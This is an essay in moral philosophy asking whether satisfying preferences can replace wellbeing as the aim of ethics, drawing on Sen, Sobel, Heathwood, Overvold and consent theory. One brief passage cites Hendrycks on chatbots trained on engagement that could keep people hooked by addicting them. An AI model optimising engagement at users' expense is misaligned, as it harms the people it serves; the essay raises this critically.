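# Whether satisfying preferences can replace wellbeing as the aim of ethics

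## Wellbeing, preferences and what it means for one to stand in for the other

In philosophy, wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. A preference is a person's ranking of one option or state of affairs above another. Many moral theories treat wellbeing as important, and utilitarians hold that it is the only thing that counts and that the right act is the one that produces the most of it overall. But wellbeing is hard to measure, while people act on their preferences and will report them when asked. Economists therefore often use preferences in place of wellbeing, and machine-learning researchers train some systems on people's choices and ratings so that the systems behave as people want. Whether preferences can stand in for wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is, which preferences are meant, and why preferences should count.

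### What wellbeing might consist in

Wellbeing is what is good *for* a person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes from moral and aesthetic value. A donation to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but whether it is good for the donor remains an open question. A theory of wellbeing has to list the things that ultimately make a life go well and explain why they do so. Two philosophers can agree on the list and disagree about the explanation, and much of the dispute about preferences is of this kind.

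Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. J. S. Mill added quality, so the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could be worth more than any amount of a lower pleasure. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who got no enjoyment from it. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that could give someone the experience of writing a great novel while she wrote nothing. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a serious mistake. If he was right, something besides experience matters. Hedonists can reply that the intuition against plugging in is a useful habit rather than an insight, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it.

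On preference satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. (Philosophers more often speak of desires, which need not involve a comparison.) *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) explains that a preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs comes about, even if the person feels nothing. The theory can therefore handle the experience machine. The would-be novelist wants to write a novel, and on the machine she does not write one, so her preference is unsatisfied. According to *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014), most or all defenders give stronger desires more weight, but they have two ways to assess a whole life. They can add up the satisfactions and frustrations within it, or they can ask which life the person most wants to lead. The answers may differ, because someone can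 prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction. Critics of every version point to preferences that seem ill-informed, malicious, pointless or too remote from the person's life to affect it.

Objective list theorists think that several things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good even for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some explain the list by an account of human nature, while others see no need for a common explanation. Opponents call the view élitist, and some theorists respond with a hybrid on which the items benefit a person only when she also wants or enjoys them. The charge of élitism is weaker than it sounds, though, because a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone could believe that poetry is better for people than darts and still believe that nobody may interfere with darts players.

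### Which preferences

In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks sorts preferences into revealed, stated and idealised ones. This classification is useful, but it combines two distinctions. Revealed and stated preferences differ in how an observer learns of them, while idealised preferences differ from ordinary ones in the thinking behind them. A person can state a preference that rests on a mistake, or reveal one that she has thought through carefully.

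A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from someone's choices. A diner who orders the chicken salad when steak is also on the menu reveals a preference for the salad, at least at that restaurant on that evening. This method is attractive because nobody has to guess what the diner wants or claim to know better than she does. Its weakness is that people choose between options as they understand them, so someone who unknowingly buys a defective used car did not prefer a defective one.

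Stated preferences are the ones people report when asked, including ratings and comparisons. People who aren't facing temptation when they answer may well report their more stable aims. They may also report what sounds admirable. Hendrycks gives the example of people who overstate their commitment to recycling in a survey.

An informed preference is one that a person has, or would have, with accurate information and adequate reflection. Fumagalli breaks this into a condition on information and a condition on consistency. The standard example of consistency is transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and Fumagalli allows that how much information a person needs may vary with the choice she faces. An ideal preference is the extreme case, the preference a person would have with complete information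 and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli defends the moderate version and regards the extreme one as untenable. In either case, an observer usually has to infer the preference from choices, reports and other evidence, which requires deciding what counts as a mistake.

Preferences also differ in what they are about. In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, Sobel (1998) describes a choice between preserving 10,000 acres of rainforest and getting an important boost to one's career. A person's preference all things considered can be for the forest even if her self-regarding preference, the one about how her own life goes, is for the career boost. An economist's utility function for her, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers, would normally give the forest the higher number. Sobel complains that decision theorists too often leave it unclear whether such numbers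 represent wellbeing or only what is worth choosing in light of everything the person cares about.

### An invented case

Suppose Ana opens a video app on 8 evenings in 10, though she says she would rather read. After evenings spent reading, she reports better mood and sleep.

A company building a system to help Ana with her evenings would have to decide what the system should aim at. Her choices suggest that she prefers the videos, but she says she prefers reading. Hendrycks describes a similar problem with chatbots. Designers could treat the time people spend with a chatbot as a revealed preference for it, and might end up with one that keeps people engaged by addicting them.

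The record does not include Ana's informed preference. She might choose the book if she had her sleep reports in front of her at nine in the evening, or she might already know the videos' downsides and judge them worth it after a hard day. Her mood and sleep reports are evidence of how her life is going rather than of what she prefers, and a hedonist would give the mood reports a lot of weight. But even these reports are less conclusive than they look. If Ana tends to read on days when she is already calm and rested, better reports on those days are not all due to the book.

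### Three ways for preferences to stand in

People who put preferences in the place of wellbeing may be relying on any of three claims, and each needs a different defence.

The constitutive claim is that wellbeing consists in preference satisfaction. John Harsanyi, an economist whom Heathwood quotes, held that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". If he was right, and if Ana's preference for reading is the one that counts, then an evening with a book is better for her because she prefers it, and there is no further fact about her good that her preference could fail to match. Fumagalli's formulation suggests a test, which is to compare two situations that are identical except that a person's preference is satisfied in only one of them. If she is no better off in that one, the claim is false for preferences of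 that sort. Derek Parfit described what he thought was such a case, in which someone hopes that a sick stranger will recover, and the stranger does, but the person never hears about it. Defenders often answer counterexamples by narrowing which preferences count, so a counterexample may refute one version of the claim but not the next.

The constitutive claim could also be false even if satisfaction and wellbeing always went together. People might, when they think clearly, prefer things because those things are good for them, and then satisfying their preferences would not be what makes their lives good. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes this objection, citing Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion rather than the reverse. No survey of satisfied and unsatisfied people could settle the disagreement, because it is about what explains wellbeing.

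The evidential claim is that preferences indicate what is good for a person but don't make it good. Economists held something like this before many of them moved to the stronger view. In 1920, A. C. Pigou wrote that wellbeing consisted of states of consciousness. He wanted something a scientist could measure and, according to Heathwood, settled on money, which measures wellbeing indirectly through people's desires. Hausman and McPherson (2009) return to an evidential position in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They say that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve those interests. An economist can accept this without choosing among the three theories of wellbeing.

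A single bad choice does not refute the evidential claim. The claim fails for a given group of people and a given kind of choice if those people were considering something other than their own interests, or if they judged their interests badly. The rainforest case is an example of the first failure, and the defective car is a minor example of the second. Naming these conditions is not enough. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), a critical note, argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available. Showing this requires a separate sign of wellbeing to compare the preferences with, such as Ana's mood and sleep, and choosing that sign is likely to bring back some of the disagreement about what wellbeing is.

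According to the replacement claim, morality should answer to people's preferences whether or not satisfying them makes those people's lives go better. Sobel defends a version he calls the autonomy principle. On this principle, each person is due some weight in moral reflection, and an informed person decides for herself where to put it, knowing how it will be added to other people's. Someone who loves rainforests, for example, may put hers on the forest. Sobel argues for this view with a dilemma. If everything that matters to a person is part of her wellbeing, then she cannot knowingly sacrifice her wellbeing for anything, which is absurd. If some of what matters to her is not part of it, then a morality that promotes only her wellbeing leaves out things she may care about most, and she could reasonably object to being represented that way.

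Evidence that people's preferences harm them does not count against the replacement claim, because its defenders already grant that this happens. Cases where the strength of a person's moral claim does not match the strength of their preference are a bigger problem. *Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim to other people's help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to their help in getting food. Scanlon took such cases to show that we compare claims by an objective standard, though he admitted that the reasons for doing so seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. The replacement claim also faces a problem if the only reason anyone can give for deferring to preferences is that people usually know what is good for them, because that reason supports only the evidential claim, which depends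 on evidence that preferences track wellbeing.

These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose the makers of the video app answer a complaint by saying that Ana chose to open it. If they mean that her choice shows the app is good for her, her sleep reports are a fair reply. If they mean that they ought to respect her choice even if it harms her, the sleep reports are irrelevant, and the question is why her choice at nine in the evening has more authority than what she says the next morning. Some economists avoid all three claims because, as Fumagalli mentions, they use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. This usage is consistent, but a rise in welfare in this sense is not by itself a reason to think that anyone's life has gone better.

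### The order of the judgement

Which claim one needs depends on one's aim, and moral theories have different aims. Consequentialists judge acts by the goodness of their outcomes. Wellbeing is their sole aim only if they also accept welfarism, the view that an outcome's goodness depends only on the wellbeing of the individuals in it. Egoists hold that a person's strongest reason is always to advance her own wellbeing. On consent-based views, some ways of treating a person are permissible only if she has agreed to them. Contractualists ask which principles people could reasonably reject. Adams (2001) stresses that "reasonably" in Scanlon's version already has moral content and does not mean "to one's strategic advantage".

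Someone choosing or judging a preference-based objective can therefore work through six questions in order, because a bad answer to an early question can make good work on later ones irrelevant.

1. What does the moral theory ask for? If the issue is whether Ana agreed to something, data about what she enjoys will not resolve it, however good the data are.
2. Which of the three claims connects preferences with that aim? The constitutive claim calls for a philosophical argument about wellbeing, the evidential claim for proof of reliability, and the replacement claim for a reason to defer to people even at a cost to them.
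3. Which preference data does the objective use? Two designers who agreed on everything so far could still build opposite systems for Ana, one from her evenings on the app and one from what she says about them.
4. What does optimising the data do? Choices that were decent evidence while nobody was trying to influence them may stop being so once a system gains by influencing them. Part of the reason Ana opens the app so often may be that its designers have worked on getting her to.
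5. How does the objective combine different people? A utility function that ranks Ana's options does not by itself settle how much a gain to her counts against a loss to her neighbour.
6. How will anyone check the result? The check has to use something other than the score that the system is raising. If the score is the number of evenings on which Ana opens the app, then a move from 8 in 10 to 9 in 10 is a success by definition, and it would take her mood, her sleep or her own considered verdict to show that it was a loss.

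## What consequentialism and egoism must assume before wellbeing is their aim

Consequentialists tell people to bring about the best outcome they can, which requires a theory of what makes outcomes good. Wellbeing is only one candidate. G. E. Moore, himself a consequentialist, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than a filthy one even if nobody could ever see either. He ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty among the greatest goods, and he denied that their value was just the value of the pleasure in them. W. D. Ross, who wasn't a consequentialist, thought knowledge good in itself, and a consequentialist can adopt that view. Fred Feldman adjusts the value of a pleasure according to whether the person deserves it. David Braybrooke, whom Sobel cites, wants to promote the meeting of basic needs. Amartya Sen has proposed counting the violation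 of a right as a bad feature of the outcome, in addition to any suffering it causes. None of these writers could say which of two outcomes was better just from knowing how well everyone's life was going.

### The parts of utilitarianism

Sen (1979), in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, set out to criticise utilitarianism without disputing consequentialism. He could do this because utilitarianism combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, name three:

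- **Consequentialism:** people should choose actions, rules and institutions by the goodness of the states of affairs that result.
- **Welfarism:** the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the individuals in it.
- **Sum-ranking:** the way to combine those utilities is to add them up.

Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be person *i*'s utility in state *x*, and *G*(*x*) the goodness of that state. Welfarism is the claim that *G*(*x*) = *F*(*u*₁(*x*), …, *u*ₙ(*x*)) for some function *F*. Sum-ranking is the further claim that *F* adds the utilities together.

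People use the symbol *u* for different things. Ng (1990) distinguishes "preference welfarism", in which *u* represents preferences, from "welfare welfarism", in which it represents welfare or happiness. Someone who starts with the second but takes the values of *u* from people's choices has moved to the first. The two are equivalent only if the constitutive claim is true, and they are roughly equivalent if the evidential claim is true of the people and choices concerned.

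A welfarist can reject sum-ranking. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, imagines a disabled person, A, who gets half as much utility from any given income as B, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give B more, so A would lose from both his disability and the division. If utility rises with the square root of income, for example, B gets four times as much money as A. A rule called leximin gives priority to the worst-off person, then breaks ties by the second worst-off, the third, and so on. Under the same square-root assumption, leximin gives A four times as much as B. Both rules are welfarist because they depend only on utilities.

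### The same numbers from a tax and from torture

Sen's objection to welfarism compares a redistributive tax with an act of torture. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rich person begins with a utility of 12 and a poor person with 3. A tax moves some money from the rich person to the poor one, and they end up at 9 and 7. In the second case there is no tax, but the poor person is a sadist who tortures the rich one. The victim drops to 9, and the torturer enjoys it enough to rise to 7.

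The tax and the torture each raise the total from 15 to 16, raise the worse-off person from 3 to 7, and shrink the gap from 9 to 2. A utilitarian therefore has to approve of both, and so does someone who follows leximin or who simply wants utilities to be more equal. Changing *F* cannot help, because its only input in both cases is the pair (9, 7). Most people who favour the tax would condemn the torture, and they can do so only by using information that isn't about utility.

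Welfarists can reply that the numbers are doubtful, because torture usually does far more harm than a torturer's pleasure could offset and frightens people who hear of it. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, treats the ban on torture as a derived judgement that ultimately rests on what torture does to people's welfare. This reply has some force, because our horror of torture comes from real torture and may be a poor guide to an imagined case in which its benefits outweigh its harms. But a welfarist who gives this reply still concedes that torture would be as good as the tax in such a case.

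Another reply is to leave sadistic pleasure out, as the economist John Harsanyi did. According to the London Review of Books' *Human Welfare*, a review of Sen and Williams's book, he required the preferences that count to be free of "sadism, envy, resentment or malice". This gives the right answer about torture but abandons welfarism as Sen defines it, because excluding the sadist's gain requires knowing where it came from, and a utility number does not include that information. Harsanyi did not seem to deny that sadists benefit from having their way. As Sobel reads him, he thought that such preferences make no moral demands on anyone else. If so, he was aiming only at the part of everyone's wellbeing that he thought had a moral claim.

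Rights create a similar difficulty even when no one is sadistic. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who does not want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. They think the first wish, though weaker, may deserve more moral weight because what A reads is his business and what B reads is not. Suppose B would like to read the book but would like it even more if A had to. If each decides whether to read it, B will and A won't. But both would prefer that A read it instead of B. Respecting both people's rights therefore conflicts with Pareto optimality, the condition that no available change could give one person more of what they prefer without giving someone else less. Economists usually regard this as about the mildest condition one could impose, but someone who takes rights seriously may have to reject it.

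On a halfway position, nothing is valuable unless somebody wants it, but the strength of the want does not measure the value. Sen and Williams point out the awkward consequence that something could be extremely valuable while one person faintly wanted it, then become worthless when that wish disappeared.

### Preference utilitarianism

Preference utilitarians judge outcomes by the total satisfaction of people's preferences. R. M. Hare, John Harsanyi and Peter Singer defended versions of this theory, but they argued for it differently and counted different preferences.

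Hare argued from the logic of moral language that someone who says she ought to do something must accept the same judgement about every exactly similar case, including cases in which she is one of the people affected. To test her judgement, she must imagine being in each person's position with that person's preferences. Hare thought that if she did this fully, she would acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen to her in that position. She could then weigh everyone's preferences as if they were all her own. He held that this amounts to giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests and leads to utilitarianism.

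Even if every step of Hare's argument works, its conclusion is not about wellbeing. The preferences it combines include people's hopes for rainforests, their loyalty to their countries and their moral convictions. Sobel makes the general point that combining everyone's motivations in one imagined mind allows a comparison of what matters to people, but that this is a comparison of their wellbeing only if we restrict which motivations count. Without that restriction, Hare needs either the constitutive claim, to show that satisfying all these preferences benefits the people who have them, or the replacement claim, to show that it doesn't matter whether they benefit.

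Harsanyi accepted the constitutive claim and derived the adding-up partly from a theorem about rational choice under risk. But he did not count every preference. At first he excluded only malevolent ones, and by 1988, following Ronald Dworkin, he excluded all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people should get, whether kind or malicious. A grandmother's wish that her grandson get a job would then not count in its own right, however much she cared about it. This exclusion solves the problem of the sadist and stops popular people from getting extra weight because others wish them well, though it also makes the theory ignore some of the things people care about most.

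Singer based *Practical Ethics* (1979) on the equal consideration of interests, which he understood largely in terms of preferences. This helped him explain what is wrong with killing a person who has plans, since her death prevents her from carrying them out. He later changed his mind and defended hedonistic utilitarianism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. He was an impartial consequentialist throughout, so that position is compatible with both views of what is good for people. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be faithful, he isn't, and she never finds out or suffers any effect. A preference utilitarian counts his infidelity as a loss to her, while a hedonist does not.

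### Desdemona's cake

Sobel's case against promoting wellbeing begins with a problem that arises if every preference counts as part of wellbeing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Iago and Desdemona are to share a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if it would otherwise go to waste, but she prefers an even split because that would be fair.

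A natural compromise is to give Iago and Desdemona each the average of their shares under his first choice and hers. Iago gets three-quarters and Desdemona gets one-quarter, so she loses out because she was fair. Her share shrinks further if she accepts the theory that produced this result. She then prefers the three-to-one division on moral grounds, and the theory treats this new preference as another fact about her own good. Averaging again gives her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing. Sobel concludes that a consequentialist who counts every preference as part of wellbeing leaves no sensible way to be moved by morality. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, admitted that the problem had always bothered him. He wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable" but could not find a coherent position.

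According to Sobel, Desdemona said how she would divide the cake if it were up to her, but the theory required what she wanted to put into a procedure that would then take care of fairness. People choosing a film make the same distinction when they say "I vote for this one, but let's see whichever wins". If Desdemona had known how the procedure worked, she could have asked for the whole cake, and averaging her request with Iago's would have given them half each.

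This is why Sobel's autonomy principle requires people to know how their answers will be used. His complaint against welfarists is that they do not let a person decide where her own moral weight goes. He compares them to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and then brings the ice cream she names. She did want it, in a sense, but she had not agreed to leave her health out of the order. Welfarism also has the odd implication that someone alone on a desert island would have a duty to do what was best for her, even if she cared more about something else and nobody else was affected.

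Sobel's argument gives some support to replacing wellbeing with preference satisfaction, but only in a narrow version. It counts only informed preferences that the person offers knowing what they will be used for. An observer would record Desdemona's honest choice of half the cake as her revealed preference, but that choice is the wrong input for Sobel's principle. The principle also leaves open how much weight each person gets. Sobel presents it as a rule for how someone may use a fixed share, so it gives Scanlon's monument-builder no larger claim on other people than he had before.

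Sobel partly accepts Sen's objection that an idealist's willingness to sacrifice everything for a cause does not make it acceptable for other people to ignore what happens to him as long as the cause does well. Sobel replies that perhaps a person's basic needs always make moral demands on others, and that the autonomy principle governs the rest. He also doubts that someone's preferences are fully her own if she leaves herself out of them because her society has taught her that she doesn't matter. Both concessions bring back an objective standard for deciding when to defer to a preference.

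Sobel thinks it odd to act for someone's sake in a way that goes against what she rationally wants. But a friend who refuses to help her give away her rent money may well be acting for her sake, in the ordinary sense of protecting her interests, and a welfarist can say that this is the sense that matters morally. The principle also allows an informed person's preferences to count in favour of a relative instead of herself, so someone with a large and devoted family could end up counting for more than someone with none. Harsanyi excluded external preferences to prevent this. The argument gives more support to the claim that wellbeing should not be the only aim than to the claim that preferences should replace it.

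### What egoists mean by self-interest

Egoists already aim at a person's own wellbeing, so they do not need welfarism. Their advice still depends on a theory of what that wellbeing is. A hedonist egoist should plug into Nozick's experience machine if it offers her more pleasure than ordinary life. An egoist who accepts a preference theory should refuse if she wants to write a real novel. On an objective list theory, an egoist might have reason to refuse even if she wanted to plug in.

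If self-interest is whatever a person most wants, egoism hardly gives advice at all. A miser who hoards his money and a doctor who gives hers away would both be following it perfectly, provided each was doing what they most wanted. Overvold, in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, turned this thought into an argument against identifying a person's self-interest with what she most wants to do, all things considered. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, sets it out roughly as follows:

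1. An act is self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what she is giving up, and could have done something better for herself.
2. If she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
3. If she also knows what she is giving up, what she most wants is her informed preference.
4. If self-interest is the satisfaction of all her informed preferences, what she does is therefore best for her.
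5. So no act can meet all the conditions in step 1, and self-sacrifice is impossible.

Overvold gave the example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and his sons go to college and live happily. Heathwood adds that the father knows he would otherwise have a long and satisfying life, with some spells of guilt. It seems obvious that he gives up something good for his sons. But if his all-things-considered preference determines what is best for him, he gets the better life and gives up nothing.

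The conclusion also matters for consequentialists, because they often ask people to accept a loss for the sake of others. If step 4 is right, nobody can knowingly accept such a loss.

### Restricting the preferences, or adding them up differently

Overvold's solution was to count only self-regarding preferences towards wellbeing. On his test, a preference counts only if the person would have to exist at the time it was satisfied. The father's preference for his sons' education fails this test, because they can go to college after he is dead. He therefore gains nothing when they go, so his act again counts as a sacrifice.

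A preference could pass this test merely because of how it is worded. A man who wants his wife to be happy seems to want something that requires him to exist, because she could not be his wife otherwise. Overvold therefore added that the person must have the desire because he is essentially involved in what he wants. The man's wish to see his wife's happiness, or to cause it, then counts towards his wellbeing, but the plain wish that she be happy does not. Many preferences mix the two kinds, and Sobel reports Thomas Carson as saying that on Overvold's view we would have to subtract the part that purely concerns other people.

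The restriction lets in some preferences that it should keep out. Keeping a promise essentially involves the person who made it, so the desire to keep one's promise qualifies, yet promise-keeping is a standard example of acting against one's own interests. The restriction may also keep out too much, such as the wish that one's estate be well managed after one's death, which Sobel mentions, or that one's children or team succeed, which Heathwood mentions. If a woman badly wants her team to win tonight and they win, it seems strange for a preference theorist to deny that something went well for her. Richard Brandt had once defended a desire theory and accepted Overvold's criticism of it, but in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991) he called the restriction counterintuitive and rejected the desire theory altogether, partly because, he argued, we do not think an event worthwhile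 for someone who does not like it when it happens.

Heathwood rejects the restriction and counts all the preferences. In his view, the trouble comes from asking which life the person most wants to lead, and it disappears if we instead add up the satisfactions and frustrations within each life. The father's shorter life contains one great satisfaction and the frustrations of his last moments. The longer one contains a recurring frustration about college but also decades of other satisfactions, so it can have the better balance. The father can therefore prefer the life that is worse for him, even with full information.

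This answers the case of the father, but it relies on the future he gives up. Heathwood also considers a case that depends less on the future. Alice badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. Since she stays there all evening, she may seem to get more of what she wants than she would at the disco. Heathwood replies that we cannot measure how good the disco would have been for her by the desires she has at the soup kitchen. At the disco she would have had new ones, for the song that was playing and the person she was dancing with. If these would have made the disco better for her, she made a sacrifice. If she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he thinks it is no longer intuitive that volunteering was worse for her.

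That is plausible for Alice, who loses only an evening's dancing, but less plausible where there is severe pain. Suppose a patient with an hour to live gives her last dose of painkiller to the stranger in the next bed. Her concern for him is stronger than her wish to be free of pain, and would have stayed so if she had kept the dose. Heathwood's theory seems to imply that the painful hour is better for her, which is hard to believe. He may be able to avoid this implication. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. If only attraction bears on wellbeing, giving the dose away might not be better for the patient, because she might be disposed to do it without being attracted to it.

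Heathwood's defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to measure wellbeing by choices. The father's choice is free and well informed, yet on Heathwood's theory the life he chooses is worse for him. To know which life is better for him, an observer would need to know what he would have wanted over decades that he never lived. So an unrestricted preference theory of wellbeing can survive Overvold's argument, but only in a form on which even fully informed people may not choose what is best for them. The original objection still applies to an economist who infers wellbeing directly from informed choice.

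### Sympathy and commitment

Sen reached a similar conclusion about choice in "Rational Fools" (1977), where he criticized standard economics for treating people as egoists by definition. He distinguished sympathy from commitment as ways of caring about other people. You act from sympathy when another person's suffering hurts you and you help, so your own wellbeing improves when the suffering stops. If their suffering doesn't hurt you, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment.

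Suppose two people each give £100 to famine relief. One has been upset by the news and feels better after giving. The other feels little and would enjoy spending the money, but believes she ought to give. An observer who inferred wellbeing from their identical choices would record the same gain for both. On Sen's account, the first donor may have gained, while the second has probably made herself worse off. Heathwood would agree that someone who gives to avoid guilt can gain by it. If not giving would have made him so miserable that giving was best for him overall, he has been generous but has not literally made a sacrifice.

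Sobel finds the distinction convincing but thinks some motives are hard to classify. Being pained by someone else's pain is often already a moral response, so the painful feeling does not prove that the motive was self-interested. Loyalty is also difficult, because people can want their country or department to do well beyond any benefit to themselves without this being a moral commitment. Anyone who sorted preferences into selfish and moral would therefore misclassify many of them.

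### From one person's good to everyone's

An egoist who has settled all this still has a theory about one person, and welfarism alone does not extend it to anyone else. The function *F* could be *u*₁ alone, so that the goodness of the world depended only on how person 1 was doing, and still meet the definition of welfarism. Impartiality rules this out by requiring that exchanging two people's utilities leave the goodness of the outcome unchanged. Sum-ranking and leximin both satisfy impartiality, but neither explains why an egoist should accept it.

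J. S. Mill tried to supply a reason in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to the aggregate of all persons. Critics have objected that this does not make the general happiness a good to each person. Mill later explained in a letter that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, the sum of them must be a good. That is more defensible, but it assumes that each person's happiness is good without qualification, and not just good for that person, which an egoist need not grant.

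Henry Sidgwick argued that an egoist who claims that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe is open to argument, because from there it is no more important than anybody else's. But she may claim only that *she* ought to seek her own happiness. Sidgwick thought the separateness of persons was real and fundamental, and he could find no argument that would persuade her to give up this claim. He came to believe in a dualism of practical reason, in which reason supports both egoism and impartial benevolence even though they can conflict. He saw no way to resolve the conflict unless something such as a just God made duty and self-interest coincide.

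Replacing wellbeing with preferences does not explain why someone should satisfy other people's preferences as well as their own. Someone who happens to care about strangers already has a motive to help them, but someone who doesn't care is in the same position as Sidgwick's egoist. Hare tried to solve this problem with an argument from moral language, but it works only on people who are willing to make moral judgements in his sense.

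| Position | What it needs before wellbeing is the aim | What it needs before preferences can stand in |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Welfarism | The constitutive or evidential claim, or the replacement claim instead of welfarism |
| Utilitarianism | A theory of wellbeing, since it already includes welfarism | The same, plus numbers that can be added across people |
| Preference utilitarianism | The constitutive claim for every preference it counts | A rule about which preferences count, such as Harsanyi's exclusions |
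| Sobel's autonomy principle | It gives up wellbeing as the aim | Informed preferences that people offer knowing their use, and perhaps a guarantee of basic needs |
| Egoism | A theory of self-interest that allows for self-sacrifice | Overvold's restriction, or Heathwood's sum of satisfactions within a life |
| The step from egoism to everyone's good | Impartiality | Impartiality, and a way to compare different people's preferences |

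## Why consent is neither a preference nor a benefit

Consequentialists and egoists both judge an act by how well things turn out for someone. People who hold consent-based views begin with what people owe one another. A homeowner has a claim on her neighbours that they keep out of her garden. If one of them walks in uninvited, he wrongs her, even if he does no damage and she never hears about it. If she has told him he may come in, she has waived the claim, and he does not wrong her by entering. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right.

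The waiver removes only the homeowner's objection. Her neighbour may still have good reason to stay out, for example if he has promised to be somewhere else or plans to poison the cat.

### A state of mind or a communicated act

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is the state of mind of waiving one's objection to an act, and that saying "yes" is only evidence of it. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, thinks that moral relations between two people change only if one of them has communicated something to the other.

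Suppose Priya decides that her flatmate may borrow her bicycle, but before she can tell him, he takes it without asking. On Alexander's view she had consented, so he did not violate her right. He may still be to blame, because he had no evidence that she had agreed. On Kleinig's view he took the bicycle without her consent. Suppose instead that he asks, and she mishears the question and nods. Alexander would say she has not consented, though her flatmate is hardly to blame for thinking she has.

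The mental view is attractive because it leaves people in control of their rights, which they cannot lose by misspeaking. The argument for requiring communication is that consent changes what other people may do, so they ought to be able to tell whether they have it. *Permissive Consent* adds a more fundamental argument. Someone who consents is trying to change another person's reasons partly by getting him to recognise that she is doing so, and she cannot do that by thought alone.

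Neither view treats consent as a preference. Even for Alexander, Priya consents only if she waives her objection to her flatmate taking the bicycle. She could hope that her flatmate will take it and still not have waived that objection.

### Four short cases

Priya wants her bedroom green and has already bought the paint. While she is away, her flatmate uses it to paint the room. Her preference is satisfied, but she had not given him permission.

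Priya's flatmate asks if he can hold a party in their living room. She says yes but hopes he will change his mind, so she has consented to something she would prefer not to happen. Her answer reveals a preference in the economist's sense, but only for saying yes over saying no, and she may simply want to avoid an argument.

A woman gives a kidney to a stranger because she thinks she ought to. She understands the operation and nobody has pressured her, so her consent is valid. But losing a kidney and spending weeks in pain probably leaves her worse off, unless she gets a good deal of satisfaction from the gift.

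A patient refuses a flu vaccine, and a nurse injects him with it while he is asleep. The vaccine saves him from a serious illness that winter. The nurse has still wronged him, even though he benefited.

### When consent promotes wellbeing

Many people defend voluntary agreements because they expect the agreements to make people better off. That expectation depends on extra assumptions. Suppose a company offers Ben £2,000 to take an experimental drug for a month, and he agrees.

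Ben has to know what the drug may do. If the company hides a 1 in 20 risk of liver damage, he has agreed to a safer trial than the one he is entering, and his agreement is very little evidence about whether the real one is good for him. He also has to be competent to use the information. A man with a high fever might repeat the figure correctly and still not understand that the risk applies to him.

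Ben's alternatives have to be acceptable. If his landlord is about to evict him, the trial may be his best option. His agreement is then still good evidence that the offer makes him better off, but poor evidence that the deal is decent. Banning such trials could hurt him unless somebody also helped with the rent. Coercion is a clearer failure, because the person who wants the agreement has deliberately made the alternatives bad. Someone who hands his wallet to a mugger does better than he would by refusing, but worse than if the mugger had left him alone.

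Ben's agreement shows that the trial is good for him only if his aims are also self-regarding. Perhaps his mother died of the disease and he wants to spare other families. He could then choose the trial freely, with all the facts, even though it is bad for him. The trial might still raise overall wellbeing, but his consent doesn't show that it would.

The last assumption is that nobody else gets hurt. Ben and the company can waive only their own claims. If the drug makes him drowsy and he drives to work, he puts others at risk without their consent, and their losses could exceed everything he and the company gain.

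Information, competence and self-regarding aims closely match the conditions Hausman and McPherson set for treating preferences as evidence of a person's good. Some of the five are also conditions of valid consent. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) says it is an open question in what respects a person must be informed, free and competent. In an earlier entry, also called *Consent*, Simmons (1998) says that binding consent must be voluntary, which rules out coercion, undue influence and exploitation. He adds that its content must be acceptable, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime or become a slave.

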